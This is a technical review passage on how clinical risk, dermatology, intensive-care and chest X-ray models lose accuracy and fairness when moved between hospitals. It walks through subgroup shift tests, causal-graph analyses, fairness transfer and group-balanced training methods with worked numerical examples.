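The overall error rate rises from 14% to 20.5%. Applying the source error rates to the target's mix of patients gives 18%, so the covariate part of the increase is 4 points and the outcome part is 2.5. Error rises from 14% to 19% among younger patients, entirely through the outcome part, and from 14% to 22% among older patients, entirely through the covariate part. Recalibration might help younger patients, whose risks may have changed, while older patients need a model that predicts better for people with many visits.

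The older group's error rises only because the group now contains more hard cases. The 15.4-point fall in the readmission study may likewise reflect a harder mix of patients, because the test for covariate shift found that subgroup. It does not mean the model became 15 points less accurate for each kind of patient in the subgroup.

Like importance weighting, the formula breaks down for kinds of patient the source never treated. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare sites on a shared population in which each kind of person has a weight proportional to

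p_source(x) p_target(x) / [p_source(x) + p_target(x)]

Anyone without a counterpart at the other site gets a weight of zero. A drop in performance then has three parts, each with its own remedy. If the target site has more of the cases that were already hard to predict at the source, reweighting the source data may help. If similar people have different risks at the two sites, the developer needs new outcome data or additional features. If the model does badly on people who were rare or absent at the source, the developer needs to collect records on them.

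A model can perform much worse on patients unlike those in its development data, and overall results can hide this. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divided patients at external hospitals by how closely they resembled the development data. Performance was markedly worse for the dissimilar patients in every case, but ordinary validation gave only the weighted average of the two groups. SHIFT's covariate test also requires overlap between the sites' patients, and restricting it to patients with counterparts at the source site could exclude those for whom the model performs worst.

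### The two-stage test

The first stage tests whether any subgroup above a minimum size has a covariate part larger than a set tolerance, and does the same for the outcome part. The null hypothesis is that no such subgroup exists. Users don't have to name the groups in advance. For the outcome part, SHIFT estimates L_source(x) and L_target(x) and selects the patients for whom the difference exceeds the tolerance. For the covariate part, it looks for a group in which hard cases have become more common relative to easy ones, as with the older patients in the example.

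If the first stage finds a harmful shift, the second searches for variables that could explain it. To test whether a variable explains the covariate part, SHIFT gives that variable its target distribution and keeps the source distribution of the other features given that variable. To test whether it explains the outcome part, SHIFT assumes that a target patient's risk depends only on that variable and the risk the same patient would have had at the source. This resembles recalibration with a different correction for each value of the variable.

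SHIFT then checks whether any large enough subgroup still has error that exceeds the candidate explanation's prediction by more than the tolerance. If so, it rejects the explanation, and otherwise the variable stays on the list. The listed variables are those that the data could not rule out, so a small sample, which rules out little, can produce a long list. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests tend to list more variables than necessary, and leave it to a human expert to find the real cause. Unlike the tests in the next section, the method does not need a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which.

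### Why the data are split

Accuracy in small groups varies by chance, so a search for the worst subgroup will find one that seems to have lost accuracy even if nothing has changed. If a model is 80% accurate at both sites for each of 20 separate groups, with 100 people per group at each site, the worst group will appear to have lost about 11 percentage points on average.

SHIFT avoids this by using half the records from each site to find a subgroup and the other half to test it. An accidental run of errors in the first half is unlikely to recur in the second. However, this leaves fewer records for the test, which examines only the subgroup found in the search. If that subgroup contains the wrong patients, SHIFT can miss a group for which the model performs worse.

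The test also corrects for errors in the estimates of L_source(x) and L_target(x). In a simulation with only covariate shift, a version without this correction falsely detected outcome shift as well.

### Group size, tolerance and power

For the readmission model, Singh and colleagues set the tolerance at 2 points and the minimum group size at 5% of patients. Half the safety-net records is about 3,260, so the smallest eligible group would have about 163 patients in the test, above the minimum of 100 that they recommend.

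These settings determine which patients the test can cover. The test would not flag a loss of accuracy of any size for a group that makes up 3% of patients. A group must also meet the minimum at both sites, so the test excludes a group that makes up 20% of patients at the safety-net hospital but only 4% at the academic one. Such differences are likely between two hospitals that serve different populations.

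*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) used decision trees to search for subgroups of patients for whom clinical risk models performed differently. Most of the subgroups it found combined three or more characteristics, so checking age, sex and race one at a time could miss them. The subgroups also changed with the performance measure, and the minimum group size affected the results more for some measures and models than for others.

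Singh and colleagues estimated SHIFT's statistical power, the probability that it detects a decay that exists, in two simulations where the shift affected only people with extreme values of one of ten features. In the first, the outcome shifted for 7.8% of people. Overall accuracy fell by 0.5 points, which implies a fall of about 6 points in the affected group. SHIFT detected the problem in 56% of the simulated datasets (95% interval 42% to 70%). In the second, the features shifted instead (a covariate shift), and SHIFT detected it in 94% (84% to 98%). Two existing tests for distribution shift detected the outcome shift in at most 26% of datasets and the covariate shift in at most 46%.

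SHIFT missed the outcome shift 44% of the time, so a hospital cannot treat a negative result as evidence that every subgroup is safe. The simulations also set the tolerance at zero, and the same decay would be harder to detect if the test required a decay of more than 2 points. The paper gives 8,000 people per site in one passage and 2,000 in another, so it is unclear how much data this level of power requires.

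SHIFT was worse at identifying the affected people than at detecting that a problem existed. It recovered the true subgroup with 73.7% accuracy in the outcome simulation and 41.9% in the covariate simulation. The description of the readmission subgroup is therefore less certain than the finding that some large subgroup was affected. Enock (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, recommends reporting statistical power and adjustments for multiple comparisons with any subgroup estimate, and treats such audits as a way to decide where to investigate further.

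### The count of emergency visits

SHIFT detected both covariate and outcome shifts in the readmission data, and the number of emergency department visits was its leading explanation for each. This was also the model's most important feature, with about twice as much influence on predictions as haemoglobin, the second most important. Singh and colleagues point out that when one variable explains both kinds of shift, its definition may have changed. They checked how the data had been extracted and found that the procedure for counting visits differed between the two hospitals.

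A small example shows how a recording difference produces both kinds of shift. Suppose that at both hospitals 40% of patients have many visits and a 30% risk of readmission, while the rest have few visits and a 10% risk. The target's extraction misses some visits, so it records half of the frequent visitors as having few:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as having many visits | 40% | 20% |
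| Readmission risk if recorded as having few | 10% | 15% |

The recorded P(x) and P(y|x) have both changed, although the patients and their risks are identical. The 15% arises because the target's "few visits" category mixes 60 low-risk patients with 20 high-risk ones.

Importance weighting would make the performance estimate less accurate here, because it would treat the misrecorded patients as real infrequent visitors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. The researchers set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, as a failed link between databases might. Weighting then misestimated the model's F1 score by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.09 for assuming that performance had not changed. When they instead simulated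 a population with more inactive users, weighting was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change.

After Singh and colleagues corrected the extraction of emergency visits, the covariate test no longer showed a significant fall in accuracy in any subgroup. The correction required neither retraining nor deciding which patients should get a different model. The test result is good evidence that the recording difference caused much of the covariate part of the decay, but a non-significant result does not prove that the decay disappeared. The paper does not report the model's accuracy after the correction or whether the outcome shift remained.

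Some outcome shift may well have remained, since Singh and colleagues also note that safety-net patients use emergency departments for very different reasons. A correct count of three visits could still indicate a different risk at each hospital. Similarly, a diagnosis code may be more informative at one hospital than at another, even if both extract it the same way. In an example from MGH CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), a dementia code might follow brain imaging and specialist tests at one hospital and a rushed emergency visit at another.

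The study does not report the readmission model's accuracy by race, sex or insurance status. It describes the affected patients only as those with many emergency visits, so it is unclear whether the recording error hurt some demographic groups more than others.

### Retraining for everyone or for one subgroup

Singh and colleagues also tested model updates on a neural network that predicts whether a person has public health insurance. They trained it on census survey data from Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana, where the share with public insurance was 40.4%, compared with 19.9% in Nebraska. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing 50.6% of the Louisiana sample. Using SHIFT, they identified demographic variables as a possible explanation.

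The researchers used data on 2,000 people in Louisiana to compare several updates. One retrained the model on all features and applied it to everyone. The targeted update fitted a new model that took the original prediction and the demographic variables as inputs, and applied it only to the subgroup SHIFT had found. Everyone else kept their original prediction. The AUROCs in another 2,440 people, multiplied by 100 and with 95% intervals, were:

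| Model | Everyone | Subgroup the original model served badly | Subgroup harmed by general retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

Both updates clearly improved performance, by about the same amount, in the subgroup where the original model did badly. The argument for targeting therefore depends on the last column, where the estimates are very uncertain. An interval of 24.6 to 59.2 could come from about 45 people split evenly between insured and uninsured, or from about 120 people with only a dozen in the rarer category. The interval includes 50, so the retrained model may have ranked these people no worse than chance.

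The two updates differ by 24.6 points in this subgroup, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 50 if the two estimates are treated as independent. The true interval is probably narrower because both estimates come from the same patients. The data therefore favour the targeted update, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The overall difference of 1.8 points is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly −1 to 5 under the same assumption.

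The comparison also favours the targeted update by design. Singh and colleagues found the last subgroup by running SHIFT again to look for people whom general retraining had harmed, but they do not report a similar search for people harmed by the targeted update. The table also omits the original model's AUROC in that subgroup, so readers cannot tell how much general retraining lowered it. A third update, which used only employment variables, did nearly as well as the targeted one in the subgroup that it had harmed most (63.7 against 65.0).

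Targeting still has a practical advantage because it doesn't change predictions for anyone outside the chosen subgroup. But it depends on finding the right subgroup, which SHIFT did imperfectly in the simulations.

### What general updates did to subgroups elsewhere

Larger studies confirm that an update can improve a model overall without helping every group equally. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models of surgical complications in the Veterans Health Administration on 2013 data, then followed them from 2014 to 2023. The full dataset covered 1.7 million operations. They recalibrated each model for the whole population whenever its calibration worsened.

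Six recalibrations restored the readmission model's overall accuracy and calibration. The accuracy gap between women and men had widened without updates, and recalibration returned it almost to its original size. The accuracy gap between Black and White patients hardly changed. The pneumonia model's accuracy had fallen more for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration improved it for both groups without closing the gap. Recalibration also improved that model's calibration more for men than for women, probably because men had 91% of the operations, so their data largely determined the correction.

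An update can also harm a group in a way that subgroup AUROC and calibration do not reveal. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, added laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission from the emergency department. They compared it with a model retrained on the old features. About 17% of patients had no results yet, and the updated model learned that untested patients tend to be at lower risk. Each model then flagged the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk:

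| Model | Admitted patients flagged | Admitted patients without laboratory results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on old features | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Updated with laboratory results | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| Updated, with separate thresholds | 38.1% | 18.7% |

Among patients without test results, AUROC was almost the same for both models (0.733 and 0.729), and the updated model was better calibrated. These patients lost their places on the list because tested patients moved above them. At a second hospital, the share of patients without results who were flagged fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

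The separate thresholds gave untested patients the same share of alerts as they had under the retrained model. This recovered nearly all of these patients' losses at both hospitals without another change to the model. At the first hospital, however, the recovered alerts did not reach every group equally. Among untested Black patients who were admitted, the retrained model flagged 14.2%, the updated model flagged 3.9%, and the updated model with separate thresholds flagged 11.7%.

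## Skin-condition and intensive-care models whose fairness did not transfer

SHIFT compares two sites without assuming how the variables affect one another. Schrouff and colleagues instead start with a diagram of assumed effects and test which of them differ between the sites. They applied this method to a dermatology model and an intensive-care model, both of which performed differently across age groups after moving to a new site. They also adjusted the intensive-care model to treat age groups equally at its source site, then measured how it treated them at the target site.

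### An age gap that appeared in Colombia

The dermatology model identifies a skin condition from one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. It chooses among 26 common conditions and an "other" category. Schrouff and colleagues trained ten copies on 12,024 adult cases from a US teledermatology service, where clinicians diagnose from photographs. They then tested the copies on 1,843 teledermatology cases from Colombia. Their main measure was top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition is among the model's three likeliest:

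| Age | US | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups grew from 1.05 points to 12.86. The gap between women and men stayed at about 1 point and the gap between skin types at about 6, but the darkest skin types included only 53 US patients and 131 Colombian ones.

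Overall accuracy fell from 88.5% to 79.4%, but the drop was larger for adults. The Colombian cases include 544 children, and the model was right for 85.3% of them even though it was trained only on adults. Accuracy for Colombian adults, calculated from the table, was 76.9%.

With 226 Colombian patients aged 65 or over, the 95% interval for the 12.86-point gap is roughly 5 to 20 points. The US figure is also uncertain because only 194 US test patients were in the oldest group, so a true gap of 6 points could have been measured as 1. Even so, the age gap very probably widened. It was wider still in 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where accuracy was 87.5% for patients under 30 and 66.2% for the oldest group.

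### An intensive-care model moved between units

The second model uses the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. Its source and target data come from different units of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The source covers 17,641 patients in general medical, surgical and trauma units, and the target covers 10,442 in coronary care and cardiac surgery recovery. The model is not given the reason for admission.

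| Age | General units | Specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| 30–44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| 45–64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| 65–89 | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| Everyone | 78.6% | 79.7% |

This failure is milder than the one in dermatology. The age gap was about 7 points in both the general and the specialist units, and accuracy was lowest for the oldest patients in both. The main change was for patients aged 45 to 64, who were 5 points behind the best-served group in the general units but only 1 point behind in the specialist ones. The gap between women and men grew from about 1 point to 2.7.

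### Adding the site to a causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For the skin model, Schrouff and colleagues assume that age and sex (A) affect which condition a patient has (Y), and that all three affect how the skin looks in photographs (X). They add a variable S for the site. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's distribution may differ between sites even among people for whom its other direct causes are the same. If there is no arrow, the distribution given those causes is the same at every site.

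Schrouff and colleagues call an arrow from S to the outcome "label shift", but its meaning depends on the graph. If it is the only arrow from S in the skin graph, P(X|Y, A) is the same at both sites, which is label shift within each age and sex group. In the intensive-care graph, demographics, earlier illnesses and treatments come before the outcome, so an arrow from S to length of stay means that patients with the same records have different risks at the two sites, which is outcome shift.

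An arrow from S to the features also means different things in the two models. In the skin model, it means that the same condition produces different pictures, perhaps because of measurement shift between cameras. In the intensive-care model, it means that the patients' features differ, which is covariate shift if there is no arrow from S to the outcome.

Before comparing a variable between sites, the test weights the data so that the variable's direct causes have the same distribution at both. Without this step, a difference in age alone would change how common each condition is, so the comparison could not show which arrows exist. The weights come from the probabilities of a classifier that predicts the site from the direct causes, as in importance weighting. If the variable's weighted averages still differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers draw an arrow from S to that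 variable.

Suppose a condition affects 2% of younger patients and 20% of older ones at both sites, and older patients make up 20% of the source and 40% of the target. The overall rates are 5.6% and 9.2%. Weighting each site to an even split of ages gives 11% at both, so the test shows no arrow from site to the condition. If 30% of older patients at the target had the condition, the weighted rates would be 11% and 16%, which would indicate an arrow. Photographs contain too many pixels to test one by one, so the researchers instead compare the output of a model that predicts the condition.

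The researchers checked the test by comparing random samples of the US data with each other. It gave false positives 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When they removed some of the younger acne patients from one sample, the test correctly detected direct shifts in age and condition but not in the photographs.

For the move to Colombia, the test found arrows from S to all three parts of the graph. Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 condition categories had different rates after balancing for age and sex, and pictures of the same condition differed between the countries. For instance, older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, had a median of three photographs in the US and five in Colombia.

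In intensive care, the test found arrows to demographics, earlier illnesses and treatments, but not to laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. This pattern would indicate covariate shift, but Schrouff and colleagues warn that the test for length of stay had little power. A classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart with 87% accuracy from the causes that the test was meant to balance, which means few patients in one kind of unit had close counterparts in the other. They also suspect that the reason for admission, which was not recorded, affects every variable in the graph.

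### When fairness carries over

Demographic parity means a model flags the same share of people in every group. Equalized odds means every group has the same true positive rate (sensitivity) and the same false positive rate. Schrouff and colleagues measure the gap in demographic parity as the highest group's average prediction minus the lowest group's. For equalized odds, they calculate this difference separately for people with and without the outcome, then average the two.

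If V stands for the model's inputs, the graph gives a condition for each measure to carry over:

| Measure | What must be the same at both sites |
|---|---|
| Error rate among people with the same inputs | P(Y\|V) |
| Demographic parity gap | P(V\|A) |
| Equalized-odds gap | P(V\|Y, A) |

The last two conditions work because an unchanged model gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so if a group's inputs have the same distribution at both sites, its predictions do too. Under the first condition, overall accuracy can still change with the mix of patients.

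Equalized odds therefore survives label shift within groups, even if their outcome rates change by different amounts. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this and show that demographic parity generally does not survive. With an outcome rate of π, the share of a group that the model flags is

share flagged = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

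Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups at both the source and target sites. At the source, where both groups have an outcome rate of 20%, the model flags 28% of each. If the outcome rate at the target is 50% in the first group and still 20% in the second, the model flags 40% of the first group and 28% of the second. Equalized odds holds at both sites, but demographic parity fails at the target. A flag at the target is also more predictive in the first group, where 75% of flagged people have the outcome, compared with 43% in the second.

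Equalized odds also keeps a model's overall error rates the same when the mix of groups changes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proves that equalized odds is equivalent to this stability when the only change is in the groups' shares among people with the same outcome. For example, if the true positive rate is 60% in every group, it is 60% overall, whatever the mix.

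Covariate shift can break equalized odds even when P(Y|V) stays the same. In the earlier sepsis example with two risk classes, raising the share of high-risk patients from 10% to 50% raised the true positive rate of a high-risk flag from 53% to 91% and its false positive rate from 8% to 45%. If that happened in only one age group, error rates that were equal across age groups at the source would be very unequal at the target.

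A developer who has no target data could still calculate a worst case. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive limits of the form

target gap ≤ source gap + sum over groups of (maximum growth rate × size of shift)

The growth rate is how fast the gap can widen as a group's distribution moves away from the source's. The developer has to set a limit on each group's shift in advance, which is difficult when nobody has studied the hospital's patients.

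### Equalizing error rates at the source

Fairness post-processing changes the predictions of a trained model, often by giving each group its own threshold. Lowering a group's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. Separate thresholds can therefore equalize both rates across groups only where all the groups' ROC curves meet. Otherwise, the method must randomize some predictions.

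Schrouff and colleagues used a published post-processing algorithm to equalize the intensive-care model's error rates across age groups in the general units. There, the equalized-odds gap fell almost to zero and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the specialist units, however, the same adjustment made the model less fair by both measures, raising the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 11.4.

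Adjusting for demographic parity also worked at the source, but at the target the demographic parity gap rose from 0.066 to 0.078. This increase is small compared with the variation between copies of the model, so the adjustment did not improve parity at the target but did not clearly worsen it either. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* likewise reports that fairness achieved at the source did not transfer.

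An invented example shows how a successful correction at the source can cause harm elsewhere. Suppose risk scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and patients with long stays score 1.5 higher on average than others of the same age. At the source, older patients score 0.5 higher than younger ones with the same outcome. Equalizing the error rates therefore requires a threshold 0.5 higher for older patients. At the target, where most patients of any age might receive similar drugs after heart surgery, older patients score no higher than younger ones. The true and false positive rates are then:

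| Site and thresholds | Younger patients | Older patients | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, one threshold | 60% and 11% | 77% and 23% | 15 points |
| Source, thresholds by age | 69% and 16% | 69% and 16% | 0 |
| Target, one threshold | 60% and 11% | 60% and 11% | 0 |
| Target, thresholds by age | 69% and 16% | 50% and 7% | 14 points |

The higher threshold offsets a difference between age groups that exists only at the source. At the target, it makes the model miss half of the older patients who have long stays. Because P(V|Y, A) differs between source and target, equalized odds at the source does not guarantee equalized odds at the target.

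Setting the thresholds with target data would avoid this. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that needs the target's features and group labels but not its outcomes. It estimates each group's outcome rate at the target, corrects the predicted risks with group-specific multipliers like those in the opioid case, and chooses thresholds that flag the same share of each group. On US census income data, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

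Asiaee and Aryan created the shift in those data by resampling, which kept P(X|Y, A) the same, as the method requires. The intensive-care units probably do not meet that requirement, since their patients differed in earlier illnesses and treatments. In a simulation, enforcing demographic parity also raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.03 to about 0.15. A hospital that wants equal error rates would need outcomes from its own patients in every age group, and the thresholds would be imprecise for small groups.

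### Using only stable features

Another remedy is to leave out features that would prevent accuracy or fairness from carrying over. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) uses a causal graph to select the features that remain. Schrouff and colleagues worked out what this would leave in simplified versions of their two problems, requiring equalized odds for diagnosis and demographic parity for predicting future outcomes:

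| What the site affects directly | Usable inputs for diagnosis | Usable inputs for predicting the future |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | Photographs | All features |
| Features only | Demographics | None |
| Outcome only | None | None |
| All of these | None | None |

If the causal graph has an arrow from the site to the outcome, no set of inputs qualifies, because the method requires accuracy as well as fairness to be stable across sites. If it required only fairness, a diagnostic model could still use photographs, since label shift within groups does not affect equalized odds. The intensive-care model would have no usable inputs under Schrouff and colleagues' graph, even though their test found no arrow from the site to length of stay. A model without inputs satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds at every site, but it is useless because it gives every patient the same risk.

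Feature selection is also poorly suited to photographs because a single pixel has no stable meaning. Developers can mask the irrelevant parts of an image, but they need a mask for every training image, and the unmasked area may still differ between sites.

Ploddi and colleagues describe two less demanding rules that aim to preserve overall performance rather than fairness. The first is to keep only the direct causes of the outcome. The second is to keep the outcome's Markov blanket, the set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. In the skin graph, the first rule would mean keeping age and sex and discarding the photographs, so it is unsuitable for diagnosis.

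Dropping a feature that behaves very differently at other sites could still help a hospital, even if it doesn't guarantee fairness. Schrouff and colleagues call manual feature engineering promising because it has made models based on health records more robust to shift. The work they cite did not measure its effect on fairness.

### How far to trust the graph

All of these conclusions depend on a graph that the researchers assumed. The tests check for arrows from the site but not for the other arrows. Schrouff and colleagues call their graphs purely illustrative and say nobody should use them for medical purposes without validation.

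In the skin graph, the direction of the arrow from the condition to the photographs is debatable. It makes sense for the disease itself, but the recorded label is an opinion that dermatologists formed by looking at the photographs. If dermatologists at two sites would label the same picture differently, P(Y|X) differs because of measurement shift in the outcome, which could appear in the test as a difference in how common the conditions are. Biopsies confirmed some of the labels in the Australian data, and Schrouff and colleagues say that only detailed knowledge of the dataset can reveal this difference.

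The tests can miss an arrow that exists, particularly when there are few patients or the causes are poorly balanced. The researchers therefore recommend using the tests to find possible problems, not to certify that a feature is stable.

The graph does matter, however, because its structure can determine whether a remedy works. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) showed this with handwritten digits and coloured noise. The model had to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour usually indicated the answer. The researchers balanced the training data so that colour and digit were unrelated. When colour and digit affected separate parts of the picture, balancing reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.54 to 0.02. When the noise depended on both the digit and the distracting factor, the gap was 0.55 even after balancing, and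 accuracy in the worst-served group was zero. The researchers knew the true graph because they had made the pictures, whereas hospitals do not know the true graph for their data.

### Later evidence from dermatology

A simpler explanation for the age gap in Colombia is a different mix of skin conditions, since older patients there may more often have had conditions that were rare in the US data. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues tested a newer model on 2,250 patients from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its top-3 accuracy was 74% on clinicians' photographs and 71% on patients' own, compared with 83% on held-out cases from its development sources. Resampling the new cases to match the development data's mix of conditions raised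 accuracy to 84% on clinicians' photographs and 79% on patients' own.

Age, sex and skin type were not significantly associated with the newer model's errors, but several categories of condition were. This does not contradict the Colombian result, because the analysis adjusted for the type of condition. Accuracy could still be lower for older patients overall if they more often had unfamiliar conditions. However, the mix of conditions cannot fully explain the Colombian result, because accuracy for seborrhoeic keratosis rose with age in Colombia but not in the US, although these comparisons involve few patients.

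Rikhye and colleagues also recalibrated the model, which raised top-3 accuracy by about 4 points for clinicians' photographs and 8 for patients' own. Adjusting the scores for several conditions separately can change which three rank highest for a patient, whereas recalibrating a yes-or-no prediction leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. The researchers say recalibration needs only the expected mix of conditions, but they fitted it using labels for a fifth of the new cases. Retraining the whole model with new cases of the rarer conditions gained about 13 points without changing its performance across demographic groups. Retraining only the final layer gained about as much overall.

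Adding training data from another site does not guarantee a smaller gap. When Schrouff and colleagues trained their model on both US and Australian cases, the age gap in Colombia was 11.4 points for top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first choice. The gap was 11.5 points when the model was trained on US data alone.

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, had more success with synthetic images. They trained an image generator on labelled US cases and unlabelled Australian and Colombian ones, then added its images, half of women and half of men, to the classifier's training data. When the real training data included at most 100 cases from the less common sex, sensitivity for high-risk conditions in Australia rose by 63.5%, and the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. The journal article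 gives these figures for three high-risk conditions, but the 2023 preprint gives the same figures for four, so it is unclear which set they cover.

The imbalance between the sexes in that test was deliberately exaggerated, and the sex that was rare in training was the more common one in Australia, so the setting favoured synthetic images. The test also concerned a gap between the sexes, whereas the original model's large gap was between age groups.

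## Group-balanced training tested on chest X-ray classifiers

Group-balanced training gives a small group more influence on a model by changing how much each group's existing images count, rather than by adding synthetic ones. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several such methods on chest X-rays. The best methods closed large gaps in error rates between groups at the source hospital, but a model with a small gap there often had a large one elsewhere.

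### Hospitals, drains and age as shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that the hospital where an X-ray was taken can be a shortcut. They trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of images were labelled as pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, where 1.2% were. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the test images with pneumonia and 20% of those without. Ranking the test images by hospital alone, with Mount Sinai above NIH, therefore gave an AUROC of 0.86.

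A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. As in the opioid case, pairs of patients from different groups raised the overall figure.

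To test whether the network used this clue, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at a third hospital system, in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gain at the training hospitals clearly did not extend to Indiana.

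Classifiers can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut for detecting disease. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found that five detected pneumothorax better when the patients who had it also had drains. A model that relies on drains does worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

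Networks can also predict a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from an X-ray. If enlarged hearts are more common among older patients, a network that detects age can raise the score of every patient who looks older. This may improve its average accuracy but cause it to miss more of the young patients with enlarged hearts.

### Resampling by group

The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of training images from each group. This is equivalent to giving each image the weight

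weight = (1/number of groups) ÷ (group's share of the images)

MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, is 61.0% White, 15.6% Black, 3.1% Asian and 20.3% other. Balancing these four categories gives each image of an Asian patient a weight of 8.1 and each image of a White patient a weight of 0.41.

The group-balancing weights depend only on the source data, unlike importance weights. They also reduce precision. The effective sample size, calculated with the formula from the psychiatric case, falls to 35% of the number of images.

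### Group distributionally robust optimization

Equal influence does not ensure equal performance, because some groups are harder to predict than others. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead aims to make the loss of the worst-served group as small as possible:

choose the model that minimizes max(L₁, L₂, …, L_m)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an efficient way to train neural networks for this goal. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, the algorithm updates the weights by

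new q_g = q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ q_h exp(η L_h)

where the sum runs over all groups and η controls how fast the weights move. It then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.3 and 0.7, and η is 1. Multiplying the weights by e^0.3 = 1.35 and e^0.7 = 2.01 gives 0.675 and 1.007. Dividing by their total, 1.682, gives new weights of 0.40 and 0.60, so the next adjustment favours the second group. If the losses stayed the same, the weights after another step would be 0.31 and 0.69. Weight keeps shifting to the group with the higher loss until the losses are equal or that group has nearly all the weight.

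This method can fail when a large neural network memorizes its training data. The loss is then close to zero in every training group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. Accuracy on new images from the worst-performing group was 41% with both standard training and group DRO. With a strong penalty on large coefficients, which prevents memorization, it was 38% with standard training and 87% with group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

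They also compared group DRO with resampling, after tuning each method. The accuracies for the worst-served group were:

| Task | Standard | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land bird (Waterbirds) | 64% | 88% | 91% |
| Hair colour | 48% | 83% | 89% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 66% | 65% | 78% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Resampling did nearly as well on the two image tasks but failed on the sentence task, where it seemed to overemphasize the rarest group and reduce accuracy on the others. These tests favour both methods, because the researchers knew which clue was misleading and used it to define the groups.

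### Adversarial removal of group information

Another approach tries to stop the network from using group membership at all. An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its internal features, and then predicts the disease from them. Adversarial training adds a second predictor, the adversary, which tries to identify the patient's group from the same features. The adversary learns to minimize its own loss, L_group, while the rest of the network learns to minimize

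L_disease − λ L_group

Because of the minus sign, training favors features that help predict the disease but make the adversary fail. A larger λ gives more weight to hiding the group from the adversary.

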